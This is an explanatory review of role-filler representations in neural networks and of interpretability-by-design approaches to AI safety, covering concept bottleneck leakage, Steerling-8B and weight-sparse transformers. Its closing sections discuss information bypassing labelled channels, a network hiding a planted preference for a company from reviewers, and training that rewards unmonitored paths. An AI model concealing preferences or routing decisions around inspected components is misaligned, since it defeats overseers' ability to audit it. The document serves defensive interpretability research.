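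McCoy and colleagues also needed an assumption for their 2026 test of whether a fit can handle filler-role pairs withheld from it. A TPR can store an unrelated vector for every pair if its role vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are roles, and its filler vectors at least as many as there are fillers. They therefore added a penalty that encourages the fit to leave dimensions unused. The penalty raised the accuracy of the fit to Llama-3.1's full-stop vectors from 0% to 90% on validation examples with five withheld pairs. Llama's vectors can evidently be described systematically, but the fitting procedure found such a description only when the penalty favoured one.

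### Five role schemes for a list of letters

Analysts of ordinary networks usually start with one role scheme and compare it with other schemes. McCoy and colleagues did this for networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. The table shows the roles each scheme assigns to the letters of QMZC, and how many roles it needs for all the lists.

| Role scheme | Roles of Q, M, Z and C | Number of roles |
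|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th | 6 |
| Right to left | 4th, 3rd, 2nd and 1st from the end | 6 |
| Two-sided (letters before, letters after) | (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 0) | 21 |
| Neighbours | start–M, Q–Z, M–C, Z–end | 729 |
| Bag of words | The same for all four | 1 |

The study fitted all five schemes to ten trained copies of each of the 12 combinations of network and task, for 600 fits in total. Two-sided roles worked well throughout. For the recurrent network that reverses lists, even the worst of the ten copies had a substitution accuracy of 99.98%.

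Of the one-sided schemes, left-to-right roles generally suited copying and right-to-left roles generally suited reversing, which makes sense because a network that reverses a list has to begin with the last letter. Neither was enough for most of the interleaving networks, which take letters from both ends. *Tensor Product Decomposition Networks*, a short 2020 paper by McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, reported the same contrast between copying and reversing for digits. It also found that tree positions fit a network that combines digits along a tree, while none of the linear schemes do. The correct roles for a list such as 5, 2, 4 therefore depend on what a network does with the list and how the network is built.

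A scheme with more roles has more parameters to fit, so it could do better for that reason alone. The best evidence against this explanation is that the neighbour scheme has about 35 times as many roles as the two-sided scheme but did worse in all 12 combinations. It did worse partly because it can't tell AAABAA from AABAAA, which contain the same letters with the same neighbours. McCoy and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap, since neighbour roles did fairly well for one of the reversing networks.

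Their experiment on lists of words in large language models avoids the problem. No word appeared twice in a list, so each word's predecessor was enough to reconstruct the order. Yet 12 two-sided roles consistently fitted the full-stop vectors better than 301 predecessor roles.

### Rich schemes can imitate simple ones

Two-sided roles can match any network that uses either one-sided scheme, so their success doesn't show that a network counts from both ends. For example, the two-sided scheme has different roles for the second letter of four and the second letter of five. If the fit gives both roles the same vector, and does likewise for every other position, the result is the left-to-right scheme.

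The interpretation of the digit-copying network in the 2018 study depends on which roles are tested. McCoy and colleagues found an average substitution accuracy over five networks of 87% with left-to-right roles, 11% with right-to-left roles and over 99% with two-sided roles. The one-sided results show that the network relies mainly on distance from the start, and the researchers call its roles "mildly bidirectional". The two-sided result alone would suggest that distance from the end matters as much as distance from the start.

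To identify the roles a network uses, an analyst would have to keep removing distinctions from a successful role scheme until accuracy fell. McCoy and colleagues (2026) recommend this but don't do it, because their aim was to show that some TPR fits each network, not to determine which one. Their fits to GPT-OSS, which use one role scheme for all 25 layers, also don't show which roles each layer uses, because they would succeed even if each layer contained a different part of the information in that scheme.

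A comparison can also rank only the schemes that someone has thought of. On SCAN, no handwritten scheme did nearly as well as the roles that ROLE learned, so a researcher who tested only handwritten schemes would have concluded that the network had no clear roles.

The networks may also combine schemes. When McCoy and colleagues trained the four kinds of network to sort letters alphabetically, the best scheme differed between them. Roles for alphabetical rank worked best for two kinds, with accuracies of 97.9% and 87.1%. Neighbour roles, which had lost every earlier comparison, worked best for the other two, with 93.5% and 97.9%. One possible explanation the researchers give is that a full description would need to combine alphabetical rank, neighbours and position, in which case none of these schemes alone would be correct, even for a single network.

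### Subject or second word?

Grammatical labels are especially hard to establish because grammar and word order overlap. In "The photographer called the teacher", the subject is the second word from the left and the fourth from the right. If every sentence has this form, "subject" and "second from the left" pick out the same words. McCoy and colleagues obtained perfect substitution accuracy with subject, verb and object roles on such sentences, but they note that two-sided position roles would capture effectively the same information.

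To separate position roles from syntactic roles, they used sentences with varied structures, including passives, relative clauses and pairs of clauses joined by "and". A word's syntactic role was its path to the top of the parse tree, for example "adjective of the subject of the main verb". In this comparison, position roles fitted the seven language models' representations of full stops better than syntactic roles did.

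A full stop may be an unusual token, however. When McCoy and colleagues fitted the vectors of all the varying tokens in GPT-OSS, roles based on sentence structure did slightly better than two-sided roles on the three sentence-rewriting tasks. The structural scheme also had more roles, 1,130 against 993 for passives, so its advantage is weak evidence by itself. On syllogisms, the scheme designed for the task did better than its rival with fewer roles, 1,772 against 1,956.

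The editing experiment provides better evidence. The researchers chose pairs of edits that move a word the same distance but change the sentence structure in different ways. One edit turns "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" into "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian". The other turns "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" into "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian". Both edits move "popular" from fifth to eighth place. The researchers then applied each edit to the other sentence. If GPT-OSS stored only positions, the exchanged edits should work as well as the original ones.

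Edits applied to their own sentence succeeded 94% to 100% of the time in all eight versions of the experiment. Of the 16 exchanged edits, 12 succeeded at most 7% of the time, but the other four, all with relative clauses, succeeded 38% to 61% of the time. McCoy and colleagues rightly conclude that the edits are sensitive to structure, but the four exceptions suggest that position also matters in some sentences. Elsewhere in the paper, they consider it plausible that networks sometimes use a mixture of linear and syntactic roles.

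The same confound affects labels for learned role dictionaries. For Palangi and colleagues' role 1, "question phrase" and "start of the sentence" apply to nearly the same words. Testing a "subject" role would require sentences such as "In 1066 William defeated Harold", where the subject isn't near the start, and passives, where the first noun doesn't name whoever is doing the action.

### Encoders that hardly need roles

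On most classification tasks, a bag of words matched the four sentence encoders from the 2018 study about as well as role schemes did. McCoy and colleagues also measured the error of each fit to the encoders' vectors, as a fraction of the error on random vectors. For InferSent, the bag of words had an error of 0.19 and the best scheme 0.16. For Skip-thought, the errors were 0.45 and 0.42, and the two-sided scheme was worse than the bag of words, at 0.47.

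Tree positions gave the lowest error for all four networks, but they made a clear difference only for the two that combine words along a parse tree. The error fell from 0.25 to 0.18 for SPINN and from 0.27 to 0.17 for the sentiment network.

When a bag of words fits an encoder well, the analyst has little evidence for any particular set of roles, but the network may still use word order. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that these encoders might use a scheme they didn't test, or a representation that isn't a TPR at all.

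### Would another training run learn the same roles?

If a network can meet its training objective equally well with several sets of roles, its random starting weights may determine which set it learns. A label from one trained network might then be useless for another with the same design and data. Palangi and colleagues and Schlag and colleagues each named roles in one trained network, so their labels don't show whether the same roles would recur in another. Palangi and colleagues argue that good networks converge on similar representations, which implies that the roles would recur.

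Locatello and colleagues' experiments are a reason to check whether the learned roles depend on the random start. They trained more than 12,000 networks to compress and reconstruct pictures, using six methods designed to separate the factors that vary between pictures, six settings for the strength of each method, seven datasets and 50 random starts. The random start and the settings seemed to affect how well the factors were separated more than the choice of method did. Without labels for the true factors, they also found no reliable way to pick out the networks that had separated them well, even by reusing settings that had worked on another dataset. These networks don't bind roles to fillers, so the size of the effect may be different in networks that do.

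Fast Weight Memory recalled new word pairs far better in some runs than in others, and ROLE's accuracy also varied widely between runs when Soulos and colleagues forced it to pick a single role per word. Both results concern how well the roles work, not what they mean.

Ordinary networks look more consistent. McCoy and colleagues found that two-sided roles fitted the letter networks well on average over ten copies of each, and the fit varied little between copies of the network that reverses lists. But the researchers supplied that scheme, and it is flexible enough to fit both copies that rely more on positions counted from the left and copies that rely more on positions counted from the right, so it could hide differences between them.

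A direct test would be to train several copies of a network with a role dictionary from different random starts. The roles are numbered arbitrarily, so role 9 in one copy needn't correspond to role 9 in another. Researchers could instead count how often two words that share a role in one copy also share one in another, and compare that with the rate expected by chance. A high rate would support giving the roles names that apply to the design in general. A low rate would mean that every newly trained copy needs its own analysis, even if each copy's roles were easy to name.

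## Building interpretable roles in as a safety strategy

Being able to read a network's internals would help someone decide whether it is safe to use. *Interpretability by design* means choosing an architecture or training method that makes this possible from the start, instead of training an ordinary network and analysing it afterwards. Explicit-binding networks are one version. Other versions have since been applied to larger models or tested more strictly, and comparing them shows what built-in roles would have to achieve to be useful for safety.

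### The case for interpretability by design

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected to using models that nobody could understand in fields such as criminal justice and healthcare, and then trying to explain their decisions. She warned that this could "potentially cause catastrophic harm to society" and called for models that are "interpretable in the first place". *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

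In that tradition, an interpretable model gives its reasoning for each prediction. An explicit-binding network offers less, because its roles are one readable part of a network whose other parts are as opaque as usual. To rely on the roles for safety, a reviewer needs five premises:

- The architecture puts information about structure in a known place.
- Training gives that place a meaning that people can name.
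- Nothing important travels by another path.
- The meaning survives further training and larger scale.
- The loss of capability is acceptable.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) sets out a similar list of conditions for Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. The variables in an explanation must take part in computing the output, and the explanation must predict the effect of an edit before anyone makes it. The edit must be of a kind the model met in training, because a network's reaction to an unfamiliar state is weak evidence of how it normally works. The variables' names must be accurate, and the named variables must account for at least a set share of each output, with the remainder reported. Madsen and colleagues promise only that people can answer specified questions about the model, not that they can understand every part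 of it.

### The case for analysing ordinary networks

Most people use ordinary networks, and a new architecture doesn't make those any easier to check. A developer would have to train a replacement and persuade people to switch to it.

Ordinary networks may also have useful structure already. McCoy and colleagues found role-filler structure in GPT-OSS-20b, though nobody had built it in, and their edits to that structure changed the model's answers as predicted about 90% of the time. If roles emerge anyway, building them in may only put them somewhere more convenient.

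Madsen and colleagues reply that ordinary training rewards only prediction, so it doesn't push a network's internals to divide into meaningful units. A method applied after training may find a pattern that the network contains but doesn't use. The GPT-OSS study largely avoids this objection because it tested its account by editing the model. But the researchers had to propose the roles themselves, and the study covered only six narrow tasks.

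*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of design approaches, describes the goal as a model whose explanation is inseparable from its computation. A learned role dictionary only partly achieves this, because the role vectors are part of the computation but their labels are added afterward.

### A known place and a name for it

Explicit-binding networks meet the premise about location better than ordinary networks, because an analyst always knows which vector is the role. However, designers can't ensure that structural information appears only in that vector. In Jiang and colleagues' summarisation network, probes predicted grammar better from the fillers than from the roles.

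The evidence that people can name the roles is weaker. Palangi and colleagues named six of 20 roles, and Singh and Smolensky found that two of 50 were clear. All of the tree machine's roles are meaningful, but only because its designers fixed them in advance.

Madsen and colleagues also chose the names before training, but for topics instead of structural roles. Their software extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, then labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. Steerling-8B has a unit for each concept, and training rewards the unit for detecting its concept in the text. Each concept also has a vector that pushes the output towards certain words. To check the names, they gave another language model each concept's label and the words its vector favoured most, and asked it to rate the match from 1 to 5. The average rating was about 3.8.

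Even when concepts were named in advance, changing one did not reliably change the text. When the researchers added a concept's vector to the model's internal state after its main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. They concluded that the model's training had not included such edits. They then trained it on about 400 million tokens, adding each concept's vector at the words expressing that concept and rewarding the model for responding. After this and other changes, the average score for how strongly the concept appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25, on a scale from 0 to 2.

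Designers of explicit-binding networks could borrow this idea. A role swap in the summarisation network would also be an unfamiliar edit, but training on some swapped pairs, with the correct output for each, would make such edits familiar. The designers would then have to test the labels on kinds of swap left out of training, because success on the kinds used in training might show only that the network had learned to respond to those edits.

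### The path around the roles

A reviewer who reads a role also has to know what information can reach the output without passing through that role. In the summarisation network, the filler can bypass the role because each layer multiplies the two and then adds the unchanged filler back in.

Suppose one number in a filler is 4 when a report criticises a certain company and 0 when it doesn't. A typical role changes each number by about an eighth, so the layer outputs between 3.5 and 4.5 in the first case and exactly 0 in the second. The next layer can distinguish the two cases whichever role the network selects. An analyst who inspected only the roles would not see that the network had recorded the criticism.

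This path exists because adding a layer's input back to its output is standard in Transformers and helps them train. The network can also learn to ignore the binding if it isn't useful, because the filler alone is enough for it to work as a plain Transformer. Removing the added filler would force everything through the binding, but the filler would still be one of the two vectors being multiplied, so labeling the role would still leave the filler's content unexplained.

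### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

*Concept bottleneck models* have a much stricter design but still let unlabelled information through. The model first predicts concepts that people named in advance, such as whether a bird has a pointed beak. A second part then predicts the answer, such as the species, from those concepts alone. In principle, a person can explain the answer by listing the concepts.

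Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested this with pictures of handwritten digits. They used two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the right answer to both was always no. After training the part that predicts the concepts, they froze it and trained another network to tell from its two outputs whether the digit was odd or even. The data had equal numbers of odd and even digits, so two concepts that never apply should have allowed only 50% accuracy, but the network reached 69%.

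The extra information came from the exact values of the concept units' outputs, which are probabilities. For example, the unit for "is 4" might output 0.03 for a picture of a 9, because the two digits look alike, and 0.001 for a 0. Both values mean "no", but the next network can learn that the higher one tends to go with odd digits. In the experiment, the output for "is 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the pictures varied, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

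The concept units had finished learning before the odd-or-even task began, so training did not reward them for carrying this information. Leakage can therefore occur even when training does not reward a network for hiding information.

### Proposed fixes for leakage

The simplest fix is to round each concept to yes or no before passing it on. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti et al., 2022) repeated the digit test with 3 and 4 as the missing digits. Accuracy was 67.3% with probabilities and 50.5% with rounded values, so rounding removed the leak.

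Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. In one of their artificial datasets, uncertainty about a concept helped predict the answer, and rounding reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 51.9%. To preserve this uncertainty, they ran the concept network many times with random parts switched off, rounded each prediction, and averaged the results. This restored accuracy to 95.2% on the artificial data and kept it at 50.2% on the digits.

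Mahinpei and colleagues doubt that rounding is enough in general. They found that a modest number of meaningless concepts, even when rounded, could capture more about the pictures than expected. A single yes-or-no concept carries little information, but many together can identify a picture fairly well. The same applies to a role dictionary, where eight heads each make a nearly discrete choice among 50 entries.

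Another experiment added spare, unnamed units to the model to capture anything the named concepts missed. The answer depended on three independent properties. A model with units for only two of them still scored 0.999 at separating the two possible answers, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A network given the true yes-or-no values of the same two properties scored 0.875, so the two units must have also carried information about the third. Adding a spare unit didn't solve the problem, because it didn't reliably learn the missing property and sometimes carried information about the other two.

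Penalising correlation between concepts failed too, because two vectors can be uncorrelated and still contain information about each other. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes further designs that model the dependencies between concepts.

Leakage is at least measurable. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information that the probabilities give about the answer beyond what the rounded concepts give. In symbols, with Y for the answer, ĉ for the probabilities and c for the rounded concepts, it is

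I(Y; ĉ | c)

Parisini and Chakraborti (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two scores, one for the information that concepts leak about the answer and one for the information they leak about each other. They report that the scores strongly predict how a model behaves when someone edits its concepts.

Researchers could test role dictionaries in a similar way. In the summarisation network, one entry usually takes more than 98% of the weight, but the rest could carry information, as 0.03 and 0.001 do. They could round every selection to a single entry and measure how much the summaries deteriorate. This would reveal leakage through the role weights, but not through the filler that the layer adds back in.

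### Is some leakage acceptable?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales will do badly if it can use only its named concepts. The paper argues that the additional information is harmless if people can still correct the model by editing its concepts. Training can help keep the model correctable by also rewarding correct answers when every concept is set to its true value.

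This defence is reasonable for a doctor who wants an accurate model that accepts corrections. But a safety reviewer often needs to know that nothing outside the labelled part is driving a decision, and a model can accept every correction and still use unlabelled information. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that users of a leaky model can't fully reconstruct its reasoning, but points out that this is true of any model with an incomplete list of concepts. A role dictionary of 50 entries, most of them unlabelled, certainly provides an incomplete list.

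Madsen and colleagues faced the same trade-off. Steerling-8B represents each internal vector as a sum of three parts:

vector = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The score for each possible next word is the sum of the same three parts, so an analyst can calculate exactly how much each contributed. Removing the remainder would have forced every prediction through the concepts, but the team kept it because capability dropped so much in a test without it.

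They report that concepts account for 89% of the model's output after its final stage of training. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one. If named concepts contributed 2 to a word's score, unnamed concepts 7 and the remainder 1, the measure would be 90%, but named concepts would account for only 20%. An analyst can calculate the share for named concepts separately, and that share would matter more to a reviewer.

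### Further training and larger scale

Developers usually train a model further to follow instructions after its main training run, and a role label that was accurate before this further training may not be accurate afterwards. None of the explicit-binding studies described so far trained a network further and then rechecked its role labels.

Steerling-8B, for example, is trained with a penalty for overlap between the named and unnamed concepts. The table shows this overlap and two other measures at three stages.

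| Measure | After main training | After 150 billion more tokens | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Share of output from all concepts | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between concept names and favoured words (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The names fitted slightly better at each stage, but instruction training nearly doubled the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, which made it harder to attribute an output to one or the other. An analyst who checked only the names would have thought that the model was becoming easier to interpret.

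Overlap had also risen sharply in the last third of the main run. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to changes in the training schedule that made the task harder just as the model was getting less help from the correct labels. They had not seen the problem in their tests on smaller models.

They do have evidence that scale helps. Across models trained with a wide range of computing budgets, all four of their interpretability measures improved as the budget grew. A trend fitted to these small models predicted an overlap of 2.16 for Steerling-8B, and the actual value was better, at 1.55. But a second fit, which accounts for model size and amount of text separately and matched the small models more closely, predicted 0.62, considerably better than the actual value.

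The measures also come from a model trained without reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method developers commonly use to improve reasoning and behaviour. Such training could reward a model for using paths that its labels don't cover.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Another approach leaves the internals unnamed but makes them simple enough for people to trace. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes Transformers that OpenAI trained on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each internal unit connects to only a few others.

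For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, the researchers searched for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected units, that could do the task to a fixed standard. They froze every other unit at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing a quoted string has 12 units and nine connections. One unit early in the network becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the mark's type to the place where the string must close. This separation of where to look from what to copy resembles the separation of roles from fillers, although the designers didn't build it in.

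As in the role studies, people named these units after training. But Gao and colleagues also tested whether the network relied on the circuits. Each circuit could do its task on its own, which was partly guaranteed because the search kept only circuits that could. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely reduced performance, which the search didn't guarantee.

The best evidence is a mistake that was predicted from a circuit. The circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If each opening bracket contributes 1, a ten-token nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2, and a ten-token flat list with one averages 0.1. A nested list with 40 tokens averages only 0.05, so the network should mistake it for a flat one. When tested on long lists, the complete network made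 this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

An equivalent test for a role label would be to use it to predict a sentence that the network will misread, then check the prediction. Palangi and colleagues came closest when they linked wrong symbols to wrong answers about *Doctor Who*, but they found this link by examining errors the network had already made.

### Testing one weight at a time

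In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested how much of these sparse models people can describe without choosing a task first. They set one non-zero weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short program to describe those places, such as "inside a quotation, after a speech verb".

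To check a description, they removed the weight everywhere except where the program marked it as important. Suppose that removing it everywhere raises the model's error by 0.010, and restoring it only in the marked places reduces the increase to 0.002. The description then recovers 80% of the effect. They also restored the weight only in the other places, which should recover almost nothing. If that recovers 10%, the description scores 0.8, the lower of 80% and 90% (100% minus 10%). A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and covers no more than half the text.

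This resembles purity and coverage, but it counts effects on the output instead of members of a category. The researchers also tested each description on text that hadn't been used to write it. On the strictest version of the test, which used ten new samples of text, 15% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed. In a second pair of models trained on simple stories, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the ordinary one. In Pythia-70m, another ordinary model, 0.4% passed.

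Sparse training therefore helps a great deal, but even in the best case a reviewer would have no reliable description of about 85% of the non-zero weights. Some of those weights have very small effects, and others may need a description longer than a short program. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects did have a reliable description.

### What each design costs

| Design | What the designers built in | Source of the names | Causal test | Reported cost |
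|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role dictionary in the summarisation network | A role vector that multiplies the filler | Probes after training | None reported | About 6% more parameters, with slightly better summaries on three of four datasets |
| Named concepts in Steerling-8B | A layer that adds up named and unnamed concepts | A list fixed before training | Adding a concept's vector and rating the resulting text | Lower benchmark scores than similar-sized models trained with more computing |
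| Weight-sparse transformers | Mostly zero weights | Inspection after training | Removing the circuit, and predicting new mistakes | 100 to 1,000 times the computing of an ordinary model of similar ability |

Of the designs here, the role dictionary hurts performance least and has the least evidence that its labels are right. It may do little harm because it barely restricts the network, since the unbound filler lets the network work much as it would without roles. Its reported gains come from small networks trained for one purpose, so they don't show how the design would affect performance in a general language model.

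It is hard to isolate how much Steerling-8B's interpretable design lowers its performance. Before instruction training, the model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%. Those models used two to 16 times as much computing, so the comparison may exaggerate the design's effect. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, and concluded that the layer causes a small disadvantage that stays constant with scale. After instruction training, however, the gap was larger, with Steerling averaging 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks and five similar models averaging 45.4%.

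Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones, so they propose using them to study ordinary models. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate the internal vectors of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. A second edit, to a unit that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

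They suggest training such a sparse model on a narrow but important set of behaviours, such as deception or goal-seeking, to help developers argue that an ordinary model is safe. This would take less work than understanding the entire model, but the developers would have to know in advance which behaviours to look at.

### What a labelled role tells a safety reviewer

Suppose an agency uses a summarisation network with a role dictionary to condense accident reports, and a reviewer wants to know whether the summaries play down faults in products made by a company called Acme. The network's developers have labelled one of the encoder's roles "cause of the accident". In a sample of 10,000 phrases, the network assigns this role to 1,000, of which 950 name a cause. The sample contains 2,400 causes, so the role's purity is 95% and its coverage is about 40%.

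In one report, an Acme valve failed and flooded a tank. The network assigns "valve" to the cause role, but its summary mentions only that a tank flooded.

The reviewer can conclude that the network probably registered the valve as a cause, which makes it less likely that the network misread the report. If "valve" had not been in the role, the reviewer would have learned much less, since 1,450 of the 9,000 phrases outside the role are also causes.

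The role doesn't explain why the summary left the valve out. The network may have run out of space, or it may treat Acme differently from other companies. If roles and fillers are well separated, the cause role is the same whichever company made the valve, because the company's name belongs in the filler. A preference for Acme would then lie in the fillers and in the later layers that use them. Better separation would make the role's label more trustworthy but leave the role with even less information about Acme.

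The reviewer could learn more by changing the company name. Suppose she makes two versions of each of 200 reports, one naming Acme and one naming a competitor. Suppose also that the summaries mention the cause for 170 of the versions naming the competitor and 60 of those naming Acme, while the cause role is the same in every pair. This would be strong evidence that the network favours Acme, and she could get it from an ordinary network without labelled roles.

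Roles could still help her find out how the network does it. She could replace the role of "valve" with the cause role from a competitor's report, leave the filler unchanged, and see whether the cause reappears in the summary. If it doesn't, she could then replace the filler and leave the role unchanged.

Even if the test had found no difference between Acme and its competitor, the reviewer could not conclude from the cause role that the network has no hidden preferences. The network might favour another company, or favour Acme only in reports about injuries. To rule out such behaviour by inspecting the network's internals, the reviewer would need an account of everything that affects the output, including the fillers, the unlabelled roles and the layers that process them. None of the explicit-binding networks described so far comes with such an account. The tree machine's record of operations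 comes closest, but it doesn't explain why the machine chose each operation.

The explicit-binding studies described so far also didn't test networks with hidden preferences. Researchers could do this directly by training two copies of an explicit-binding network, planting a preference like the one for Acme in one of them, and asking analysts to identify the preference using only the roles and fillers. Giving other analysts two ordinary networks with the same difference would show whether the built-in roles made the preference easier to find.
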